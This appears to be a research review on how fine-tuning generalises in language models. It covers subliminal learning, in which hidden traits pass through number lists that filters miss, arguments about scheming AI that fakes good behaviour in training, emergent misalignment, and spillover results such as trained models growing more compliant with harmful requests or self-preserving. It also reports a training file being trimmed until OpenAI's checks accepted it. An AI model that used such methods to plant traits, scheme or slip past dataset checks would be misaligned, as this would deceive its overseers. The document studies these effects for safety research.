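In one experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a student trained on 25,800 lists of numbers named the cat 87% of the time. Students can also mention the animal when answering everyday requests, such as a request for a short story. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with computer code and written-out reasoning, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models that handle images.

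### Why the student follows the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this effect, which a toy model can illustrate. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its preference for cats is a, and its answer to a certain number prompt is a + 2b. We make a teacher by raising a to 0.1, which also raises its answer to the prompt to 0.1.

We now train a student, which also starts at zero, to answer 0.1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer, so the student ends up with a = 0.02 and b = 0.04. Training on a number prompt has given it a fifth of the teacher's preference for cats. If we add a second prompt, whose answer is a − b, the student must answer 0.1 to both. This requires a = 0.1 and b = 0, so the student's preference for cats now equals the teacher's.

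The result depends on how the student is built. If its answer to the first prompt were −a + 2b, training on that prompt alone would give a = −0.02, slightly reducing the student's preference for cats.

The same reasoning works for larger models. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix that describes how each weight affects each output on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the original model and minimises the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its first step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

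Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, and it is positive if the change affects the outputs on the training prompts at all. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees this only for the first step, near the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested later steps in a small network. The teacher was trained to recognise handwritten digits but also has extra outputs that nobody trained. The student learns only to copy these extra outputs on unrelated images, such as random noise (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026). It is given no digits, labels or teacher's answers about digits, yet it can still acquire some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits. Kitkana and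 Arora found that the overlap stayed weak but positive throughout training and contributed to this result.

The theorem applies less exactly to language models, because the student models learn from sampled numbers, which give only approximate information about the teacher's probabilities, and they train for many steps.

### The simplest change that fits

The strength of the effect also depends on how the student is trained. *LoRA*, a common method, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a restricted change to each weight matrix. The restriction is tightest at rank 1, where only 8,000 numbers, instead of 16 million, determine the change to a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights. Feng and colleagues expected that this restriction might prevent subliminal learning, but it made the effect stronger. The student that named the cat 87% of the time had a rank-1 change, while a student trained on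 the same data without the restriction named it 3% of the time.

Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the effect, as did more data. With 10,000 lists, only the most restricted students clearly acquired the preference. With 500,000, all of them did, including the unrestricted ones. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective than adding new ones. The researchers' explanation is that each new list makes memorising harder, which resembles the compression account of shortcuts.

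Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that subliminal learning requires a low-rank change and an optimiser such as Adam. Feng and colleagues found that neither is necessary if there is enough varied data.

The researchers suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change to the student, so a stronger bias towards simplicity makes the student more likely to acquire it. If so, the rule of thumb is correct about the network but useless to the person applying it, because nobody can look at a list of numbers and see that a model that loves cats would be more likely to write it. By contrast, someone who hears about the rule for inventions can go back to the data and see that it fits. The explanation is still a hypothesis because the researchers had no direct measure of how complex a preference is for the student.

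### Why reading the numbers does not help

The evidence suggests that the signal in a cat-loving model's numbers is not a link that a careful reader could notice, such as extra nines because people say cats have nine lives. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues had other language models examine the data, and none could identify the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, although it would have preserved a surplus of nines.

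Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened the signal if it came from meaningful associations. They conclude that the signal comes largely from accidental connections inside the model, though they say the experiment doesn't prove that these are the only source.

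Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model picks up the teacher's trait only if both start from the same model. Feng and colleagues did find some transfer between different models, but it was weak. The same list of numbers can therefore give one model a preference for cats and have almost no effect on another, so people can't tell what a model will learn from the list by inspecting the list alone.

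Related experiments with ordinary text are less clear-cut. In *phantom transfer*, which Draganov and colleagues reported in 2026, the teacher has a preference, such as a love of the United Kingdom, and answers everyday requests. A filter removes any answer that mentions the United Kingdom, and a language model given the target preference removes any answer in which it detects subtle hints. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even if they start from a different model than the teacher. But Feng and colleagues report that later work found faint traces of the preference in those answers, which people and language models can often identify. Data that passes a filter may therefore still contain detectable cues.

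### Checks on the model

If the signal depends on the model, a check for it has to use that model. Blank and colleagues found a check that works before the student is trained. They measured the average change that the system prompt caused in the teacher's activations, which gave them a *steering vector* they could add to the original model in place of the prompt. Across 16 animals, they found a correlation of 0.75 between how strongly the vector made a Qwen model favour an animal and how strongly a student acquired that preference. For four of the animals, including raccoons and frogs, the vector had no effect and the students did not acquire the preference.

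The vectors also helped the model predict number lists from a teacher with the same trait. A developer could in principle use this to test a suspicious dataset for one trait at a time, such as a love of cats or a love of owls. But the test would only find traits the developer had thought to include.

Hadley and Gultepe looked for the teacher's trait in the gradients that the data produced in the original model. They detected a signal when the trait came from a steering vector. They describe the method as promising for auditing data but unfinished.

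Other checks examine the model after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text and found that the differences revealed the subject of the training data. This may not work for every case of subliminal learning. A similar comparison by Hadley and Gultepe produced words such as "cats" and "owl" for students whose teachers had a steering vector, but mostly unhelpful words, such as "loneliness" and "infants", for students whose teachers had a system prompt.

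The most direct check is to train a student and ask it questions, but some questions can miss what it has learned. When asked for their favourite animal, many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen", their own name, but they still brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers. The trial also has to match the planned training closely. A developer who trained an unrestricted student on 25,800 of the lists would have seen almost no sign of a preference for cats, but training the same model on 500,000 lists would have produced a strong one.

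## How practitioners reason about a change to the training data

Training a trial model takes time and money, so researchers usually predict the result before they start. Their essays and research notes contain at least three working accounts of how networks generalise. These accounts often lead to the same prediction, but for some datasets they lead to quite different ones.

### The simplest function that fits

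The usual rule of thumb, the *simplicity account*, is that training finds roughly the simplest function that fits the data. The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a geometric version in a review of 16 papers on inductive bias. He suggests that networks learn the shape of the regions where their training inputs lie, then extend that shape to new inputs. A function that changes suddenly just outside the training data is complex in this sense, so networks tend not to learn it.

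Pope warns that this is different from preferring the shortest program. For example, when Shah and colleagues made the simple feature unreliable, the networks memorised the exceptions instead of learning the more complex feature. Pope says he continued such training for 2.5 million steps, and the network still did not switch to the complex feature.

### Inputs that the network represents as similar

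The *kernel account* starts from a single training step. Changing the weights to improve the answer to one input also changes the answers to other inputs, because the same weights produce them all. The *neural tangent kernel* measures this side effect. For a network with one output f, it is

K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)

where ∇f(x) lists how much f(x) would change if each weight increased slightly. If the lists for x and x′ point in similar directions, training on x moves the answer to x′ the same way. If they are at right angles, a small step on x leaves the answer to x′ almost unchanged.

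*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with language models that refuse harmless requests, uses an equation of this kind:

change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

Here η is the step size, G is the gradient of the loss on the training example (x, y) with respect to the model's raw scores, and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probabilities. The equation applies directly only to the first token of an answer, since each later token also depends on the tokens before it. This can be enough for refusals, because many begin with a word such as "Sorry".

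A forecaster could measure the kernel K before training, but the measurement is useful only if K stays roughly the same during training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that K stays relatively stable, in an example with handwritten digits. Pope reviews other experiments in which K gradually adapted to the training labels, but he thinks a rough estimate may still be enough to rank behaviours by how easily a network would learn them.

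Awasthi and colleagues used the kernel to prove that some spillover is unavoidable. Consider all the directions in which the fine-tuning examples can move the weights, and find the one that has the least effect on some other set of inputs. Let γ be the size of that effect. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, and some technical conditions hold, then

average squared change on the other inputs ≥ c × γ² × average squared change on the training examples

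where c depends on the network and the data. The guarantee weakens as the fine-tuning dataset grows, because more examples add more directions and the smallest effect among them can only shrink.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained small models on two kinds of input, then fine-tuned them on 32 examples of one kind with changed labels. The models' answers for the other kind changed more when the two kinds had more directions in common. A penalty on large weight changes kept the weights closer to their original values but did not stop the answers for the other kind from changing.

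Distance from the fine-tuning examples was a misleading guide to how much the model's answers would change. When the researchers spread the second kind of input more widely around the same centre, these inputs lay further away, but the model's answers to them changed more. This can happen in a linear model because the change in a weight is multiplied by the input. If fine-tuning adds 0.1 to a weight, the output changes by 0.1 for an input of 1 and by 1 for an input of 10.

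Awasthi and colleagues did not test large language models, where distance in meaning may be more informative. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' political shift was smaller on questions further in meaning from the training data, but it still affected their results on a test for gender bias.

Pope thinks the main obstacle to using the kernel is relating it to behaviour that people care about. For a network with random weights, the kernel gives a list of functions and how easily the network can learn each one. Researchers can rank these functions by frequency, but not by "how much learning them inclines the network towards liking geese", and the same difficulty applies to deception.

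### What the model was already disposed to do

According to the *disposition account*, fine-tuning strengthens tendencies that the pretrained model already has. Daniel Tan proposes this account in his research agenda, *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, and suggests that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it is already predisposed to it, because training can reuse existing circuitry. The persona account is one version of this idea. The disposition account also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that even activations from the pretrained model, before assistant training, help predict emergent misalignment.

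Tan tries to avoid the term "inductive bias", because research under that name mostly concerns much lower-level properties than a tendency to scheme or to follow a developer's intentions. He wants to measure such tendencies directly, by collecting many narrow training sets, each paired with a test for a broader trait. A forecaster could then look up how models have generalised in similar cases without a theory that explains it.

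### A thousand polite refusals

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model solely on 1,000 medical questions, each answered with a polite refusal. The table shows possible predictions from each account for three new questions.

| Question | Simplicity account | Kernel account | Disposition account |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make tomato soup? | Refuses | Usually answers | Answers |
| How many bones does an adult have? | Refuses | Often refuses | Answers |
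| Can I climb this sea cliff without a rope? | Refuses | Usually answers | Refuses or warns |

On the simplicity account, a model trained only on refusals of medical questions should refuse everything, since "refuse" is a shorter rule than "refuse if the question is medical". No training example requires the network to distinguish medical questions from others. Many people would probably still propose the longer rule, because they know other subjects exist and notice that the dataset covers only one.

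The kernel account predicts that refusals decline gradually as questions become less like the training questions. Suppose a toy model's refusal score is a sum of weights, one for each feature it detects in a question. A typical medical question in the training data activates the weights for "any question", "body" and "treatment", and training raises these three weights equally. The question about bones activates "any question", "body" and "counting", while the soup question activates "any question" and "cooking". When the score for medical questions has risen by 3, the score for the bones question has therefore risen by 2 and the score for the soup question by 1.

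The disposition account depends on the original model. Most chat models already decline some risky requests, so the refusals may make them more cautious in general. A cautious assistant has no reason to withhold the number of bones, but it might well refuse to advise on the cliff.

The last two columns of the table are less certain than they look. The kernel account also predicts a refusal if the model represents the cliff question as similar to medical ones because both involve danger. Someone who has not measured the kernel must guess which inputs are similar, and that guess is as intuitive as a judgement of simplicity. Likewise, someone who has not tested the original model can only guess how it is disposed to behave.

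### Simple goals

The developer could settle the question about refusals in an afternoon. Researchers have also used simplicity to predict which goals training will produce in a highly capable AI system, which is much harder to test. A central worry is *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate this. A model that wanted as much hydrogen as possible would have reason to give the right answers in training, so that it could pursue hydrogen later. Training could therefore produce a schemer with a very simple goal, whereas a model that is not scheming needs a more specific one. According to this argument, training that favours simplicity would favour schemers.

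The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in his report *Scheming AIs*. He complains that such discussions are often "problematically vague" about what simplicity means and how training selects for it. One meaning, which he finds in the work of the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. A well-known problem with this measure is that the length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by how many of its parameters (weights) the network uses for the algorithm. There is some reason to expect training to favour algorithms that use fewer parameters, since those that one task does not need are free for others.

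He warns against a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "a man did it" is more probable than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it". Someone who calls the first hypothesis simpler for that reason cannot use its simplicity as evidence that it is likely.

Carlsmith also estimates how many parameters a model would save by having a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, a millionth of the total. But a schemer has to understand honesty to fake it, so leaving the concept out of its goal does not save those parameters. It can save only the extra parameters needed to turn a known concept into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts,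 a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest schemer would save at most about 50 parameters. Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. It is a tiny share of a trillion parameters, but if each extra bit halved a goal's probability, as in the strongest form of the simplicity bound for random networks, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way, and nobody has measured this relationship for goals.

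If training strongly favoured simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, training a model to collect gold coins might give it that goal instead, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. If concepts that matter in training become easier to use as goals, that also favours the intended goal.

### Counting goals

A related argument, which doesn't rely on simplicity, is that training will probably produce a schemer because many goals would lead to scheming and few would not. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that networks should nearly always fail on new examples, since most functions that fit a training set do. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems.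 Almost none of the functions that fit those problems get even half of the other sums right, yet the network generalised.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. These probabilities depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Someone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give any event a probability of one half.

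In the discussion below the essay, defenders reply that one should count programs or settings of the weights instead of functions. Suppose every program has 20 bits and ignores any bits after its last instruction. A rule that needs 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs compute it. Only 32 programs compute a rule that needs 15 bits. This count favours simple rules and is compatible with networks that generalise. One commenter adds that a sufficiently capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so success at addition is little evidence about its goals.

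This reply defends counting by turning it back into an argument about simplicity, which requires knowing how many settings of the weights produce each goal. Another commenter gives an example in which counting alone would mislead. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the levels fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fitted the new data. Defenders of the counting argument can answer that this agent was far too limited to scheme.

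Belrose and Pope also object to the simplicity argument on the grounds that networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it sees a subtle sign that it could get away with misbehaving. But a sign that looks subtle to a person may greatly change the network's internal representation, so this objection also depends on the measure. They then parody the argument by saying that networks should memorise the training set and give a constant answer everywhere else, because a constant is simple. This is less convincing than their first parody, because the whole function includes the memorised training set as well as the constant, and memorising the 992 sums would take about 14,000 bits.

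Their deeper objection is that a network may have no separate component that holds its goal. They see a goal as a way of describing behaviour. If a frog snaps at flies, and every small black dot in its pond is a fly, they see no further fact about whether it is aiming at flies or at dots. They care that a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. But a forecaster predicting behaviour out of distribution still needs to know whether the frog would snap at a black pellet.

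*Counting arguments in AI safety* returned to the dispute in May 2026 with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random straight line across the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the line is chosen. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random.

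A commenter on the essay objected that human-friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possibilities. The author replied with an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, yet evolution produced legs many times. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author grants that counting provides some evidence, but gives it less weight the further the counting is from how training works.

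### Competence and values

Some researchers accept that networks favour simplicity but expect this to help networks become competent more than it helps them learn human values. The world follows fairly simple patterns, so a simple function that fits the data will usually capture some of them. General reasoning ability also improves performance on a wide range of tasks, including badly designed ones, so a system that learns to cheat a grader may still become better at planning.

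Mistakes in competence also tend to become apparent. Suppose training has taught a model that logarithms usually begin with a 2. If it uses this rule to design a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, and a capable model can find the error. Learning to value flattery along with kindness produces no such inconsistency. The model may notice the flattery, but whether it tries to change depends on the values it already has.

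Carlsmith makes a compatible point in a footnote. If training favours simplicity because real patterns are simple, that reason does not apply to goals, since (setting aside some views in moral philosophy) there are no true goals for the model to discover.

The contrast is plausible but easy to overstate. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that language models trained to follow instructions in English follow them in other languages too. Following instructions depends partly on what a model tends to do, not only on what it can do, so some desirable tendencies also generalise well. The intended goal need not be as complex as human values in general, and Carlsmith allows that it could be as simple as collecting gold coins.

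### Pilot runs and control datasets

For an ordinary change to the training data, practitioners can replace much of this reasoning with a *pilot run*, a small trial of the planned training. The result can mislead if the pilot uses a different amount of data or a different training method from the real run, as the experiments with shortcuts and number lists showed. A pilot also reveals only what its test questions cover, so the developer of the refusal dataset would need to ask about soup, bones and cliffs. Further medical questions could not distinguish between the accounts.

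Control datasets help identify which property of the data causes a behaviour. In the refusal example, one control could keep the questions but replace the refusals with ordinary answers, to show how much further training alone changes the model. Others could add helpful answers on different subjects. The toy model suggests the choice of subject matters. The table shows the rise in each refusal score, assuming training makes the smallest total change to the weights that fits the data.

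| Training data | Medical | Bones | Soup | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusals and helpful answers about soup | 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Refusals and helpful answers about bones | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on helpful answers about soup barely affects the bones question, but training on helpful answers about bones makes every unwanted refusal less likely. On the kernel account, the best controls are therefore similar to the training examples but differ in the respect that ought to matter.

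Tan plans to compare many such interventions and study how they combine, because an intervention that works on its own can cause problems later. For example, filtering the training data might remove a bad behaviour but make the model harder to align afterwards.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which changes the training process instead of the data. It relies on the finding that some concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. If h is the list of activations and u is a direction of length 1, the model continues its computation with

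h′ = h − (u · h)u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The first number no longer affects the answer, so training cannot reduce the error by changing it. The model has to fit the examples in some other way.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applied this kind of removal to emergent misalignment. The researchers found a small set of directions in the original model that four unrelated domains shared. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned made it misaligned, at a rate that rose with the amount added, up to 45.4%.

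The study also tested an explanation close to the kernel account, that the weight changes which teach the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. When the researchers removed the same directions from the weight updates instead of the activations, the misalignment rate stayed at 26.6%. This favours the disposition account, because the misalignment depended on something already present in the original model. It does not refute the kernel account in general, since other weight changes can produce the same activations.

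A developer can use concept ablation without predicting how the model will generalise, but must still choose what to remove. In the refusal example, someone who expected the model to become too cautious might remove the direction for danger. If the model was instead learning to refuse every question, it would still refuse harmless ones, such as how to make soup.

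## Forecasts scored against the trained model

It is easy to find an account of generalisation that fits a known result. A fairer test is to write down forecasts before training and compare them with the trained model's behaviour. Researchers have begun to do this for fine-tuned language models, although most of the forecasts they have scored came from other language models rather than people.

### A survey about one surprise

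Before publishing their discovery of emergent misalignment, the team ran what one member, Owain Evans, called "a little survey". They asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had a surprising one, and people did not expect it. Evans described the survey in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that runs a podcast about AI, and added that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted the result. He did not say who took part, how many they were or exactly what they saw.

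The blogger thezvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, praised the team for asking for predictions before sharing the results. People who already know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so asking first makes the survey good evidence that the result was unexpected and that most people had not considered the rule the model learned.

A survey asking people to predict one surprising result is very weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail. Suppose researchers predicted the results of 200 fine-tuning experiments and got 190 right. The other ten would become well-known papers, and a survey about any one of them would find that nearly everybody predicted wrongly. If the researchers had got only 100 right, a survey about one of the failures would look the same. Asking ten thousand people instead of ten would not help, because the survey would still cover a single dataset that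 somebody chose for being surprising.

The team originally used that dataset to find out whether a model trained to write insecure code could report that it did so, according to *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, an account by one of the researchers. OpenAI's automatic checks rejected the training file until that researcher removed suspicious examples. While trying out the fine-tuned model, the researcher happened to ask how aligned it was with human values, and it rated itself lower than the original model had. A colleague suggested asking for a napalm recipe, which the model refused to give. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AIs, and one of its answers was clearly misaligned. Only about 5% of answers to the final wording of that question are misaligned. The effect is also very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a stricter filter at OpenAI could have hidden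 it.

Some people who worry about AI say they had expected something like this for years, because they thought training would generalise in strange ways. That is a much weaker forecast, because it leaves open which datasets will have strange effects and what the effects will be, so almost any surprise would confirm it.

The rule of thumb could have supported either answer in the survey. Evans explains the result partly by simplicity, since an assistant who is bad in general is a more familiar character than one who is malicious only about Python. His interviewer, Qureshi (2026), found the result surprising because becoming broadly evil is a bigger departure from the assistant's usual personality. Both ideas of simplicity are reasonable, but Evans considers the character the model ends up with, while Qureshi considers how far the model has to change.

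### Twenty-four traits and fifty examples

Measuring how well forecasts do in general requires choosing the experiments before knowing which will be surprising. Hunter and colleagues did this with 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, sycophancy, certainty and caring about animals. For each trait they wrote 50 training examples demonstrating it and at least 100 test questions. They trained a model on one trait and measured changes in the other 23, which they call *spillover*.

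They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, which is a chat model with nine billion weights, the base model from which its developer made it, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Another language model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged every answer. It discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait and scored the rest from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

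The researchers first transformed the judge's scores so that changes near the ends of the scale count for more. With their formula, a rise from 89 to 99 counts about five times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. They also divided by the typical spread of each trait's scores to make spillovers onto different traits comparable.

Besides supervised fine-tuning, they tried three other ways of bringing out a trait: describing it in a system prompt, putting eight examples in the model's input, and using reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. They left out 24 of 240 runs because the target trait barely changed. For instance, 50 examples of neuroticism did not make any of the three models noticeably more neurotic. In the remaining runs, the average spillover was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait.

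### What a rank correlation means

The researchers scored each forecast by its *rank correlation* with the results, which measures whether the forecaster put the spillovers in the right order. It ignores their exact sizes. If d is the difference between an item's rank in the forecast and its true rank, and there are n items without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a forecaster ranks five spillovers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their true ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks are off by one, so Σd² is 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A perfect order gives 1, random orders average 0, and the exact reverse gives −1.

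The last column of the table estimates how often the forecast is right about which of two randomly chosen spillovers is larger. The estimate is calculated from ρ and assumes that forecasts and results follow a two-dimensional bell curve. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

| Basis for predicting the effects of supervised fine-tuning | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
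| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 | 76% |
| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 | 70% |
| The average effect of training that model on other traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 | 64% |
| Fine-tuning on data that targets no trait | 0.34 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, under various instructions | 0.21 to 0.35 | 57% to 62% |
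| Correlations between human personality traits | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's prediction about itself | about 0.24 | 58% |
| The spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 | 56% |

The forecasts at the top of the table all rely on experiments. Of these, the system prompt forecast takes the least compute because it needs no training. Examples in the input were an unreliable substitute for fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.67 for the Qwen base model but only 0.16 for the chat model.

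Claude came closest to reasoning about a dataset as a person would. It saw none of the results and made one set of forecasts for all three models. Sharing one set limited its score, since the three models' spillovers had an average correlation of only 0.69 with each other. But it still did much worse than the experiments. Its best score was about the same as a forecast that ignored the target trait and assumed every fine-tuning run would have the same effects as training on nothing in particular.

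The researchers asked each model to predict whether training it on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They asked in three ways, one of which showed the model some of the training examples. The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude when given one of its best instructions.

### Telling the forecaster to assume simplicity

Claude made its forecasts under ten sets of instructions. Two let it use any method or its intuition. The other eight each told it to assume a particular theory of generalisation. One of these was simplicity bias, under which training settles on the simplest feature that fits the data, and spillover depends on which other tests reward that feature.

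This instruction scored somewhere between 0.21 and 0.35 and was not among the three best, which scored 0.34 to 0.35. Those were the two without a theory and one based on subliminal learning, which told Claude to expect broad and unspecific effects. However, the differences between instructions are hard to distinguish from chance. When Hunter and colleagues ran one of the open instructions three times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, almost half the distance between the best and worst instructions.

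The result is also a poor test of the rule of thumb, because the instruction gave wording, tone and format as its examples of simple features. A person who uses the rule may have something different in mind, such as "always cooperate" or "be the kind of assistant who cooperates". Two other instructions covered such ideas. One told Claude to assume that the model infers a hidden persona or policy, and the other that training shifts the assistant's persona. A third, to assume that the model learns surface style, nearly duplicated the simplicity instruction. The different meanings of "simplest" were therefore spread over several conditions, and none of these was clearly better than having no theory.

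Judging which wording or format is simplest also requires looking at the training answers. The materials the researchers list for Claude are the trait definitions, the questions, the system prompts and the judge's scoring rules. If Claude had only these, it had to guess what the answers looked like.

### Cooperation and other surprises

Training on traits that seem harmless sometimes increased worrying ones. The table shows the largest such effects that Hunter and colleagues found with supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the three models.

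| Trained trait | Trait that increased | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Taking risks | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Ethics based on rules | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Ethics based on virtues | Spitefulness | +0.56 |

Each model has 24 × 23 = 552 possible pairs, so some large numbers would appear by chance, and the researchers trained on each trait only once. But all of these effects had the same direction in all three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

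Cooperation is the most instructive case, because the forecast based on human personality was nearly the opposite of the result. Claude made this forecast by matching each trait to its closest human equivalent and assuming that traits which go together in people would also rise together in a model. On that assumption, a model trained on cooperation should have become more agreeable and more caring. Instead, agreeableness and caring about the user both fell by 0.52. For the effects of training on cooperation, the forecast had a correlation of −0.44 with the results.

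One limitation of this method is that it uses correlations between traits in people, which have no direction, to predict spillover, which often has one. Training on honesty and humility reduced narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly as predicted, but training on narcissism left honesty and humility nearly unchanged. The method predicted changes in narcissism, power-seeking and compliance with harmful requests fairly well, with correlations of 0.49 or more between predicted and actual changes. It did not predict changes in self-preservation, for which people have no close equivalent.

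The groups of traits that rose and fell together were still similar in all three models. One group combined power-seeking with narcissism, sycophancy and claims of superintelligence. In another, caring and agreeableness moved in the opposite direction to punitiveness and spite. The last linked honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. Together, these groups accounted for about half of the variation. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account is partly right but far from complete. It doesn't explain why fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same trait have different side effects.

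### Changes that do not depend on the lesson

Some of the surprises may have little to do with the trait being taught. Averaged over all the traits used for fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B became more compliant with harmful requests (+0.56), claimed sentience more often (+0.72) and cared less about the user (−0.99). Hunter and colleagues call this shared change *drift*. Averaged over the three models, training on cooperation reduced caring about the user by less than training on a typical trait did in Qwen, so the reduction doesn't need an explanation specific to cooperation.

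Drift explains why a forecast can do well without considering the target trait. To predict the spillover from cooperation to punitiveness, the forecaster takes the average change in punitiveness after training on all the other traits. This method gave the correlation of 0.58 in the earlier table. It requires data from many training runs, so nobody could use it before a first experiment, but a developer who repeatedly fine-tunes the same model would have that data.

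In Qwen3.5-9B, drift is towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model. Almost any fine-tuning may undo some of what the developer taught the model after pretraining, the same forgetting that complicated the experiments on emergent misalignment. To check this, the researchers trained the models on three datasets that demonstrated no trait in particular. The traits moved in partly the same directions, but less far. Caring about the user, for example, fell by 0.34.

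Someone who asks which rule fits the 50 examples will miss this kind of change, because no rule in the examples produces it. They may also miss the influence of the model that wrote the answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on neutral answers from three other models. Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for one model, 0.71 for another and a statistically unclear 0.38 for the third.

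It is also hard to tell how much of the spillover was unexpected generalisation by the model and how much was already in the data. The researchers acknowledge that a natural answer never demonstrates just one trait. An example of cooperation may also be an example of going along with whatever the user wants, in which case greater compliance with harmful requests is close to what the data taught. The measurements seem fairly sound. A second judge rescored 1,200 answers, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92, although people made only spot checks.

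### Five thousand questions about failures

A developer may care more about whether a dataset will make a model deceptive than about the order of 552 spillovers. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed more than 5,000 yes-or-no questions about such failures. Each question is whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will make one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy, clearly more common.

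Ten of the datasets consist entirely of examples with a specific flaw, such as sycophantic business advice, and six contain only good answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training data, and in most of them 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples are bad. To measure a failure, the researchers gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer. In one question, a user wants to put all his savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer calls this an excellent strategy. The researchers counted a failure as having appeared only if it increased by more than harmless fine-tuning of the same model would explain, which removes much of what Hunter and colleagues call drift.

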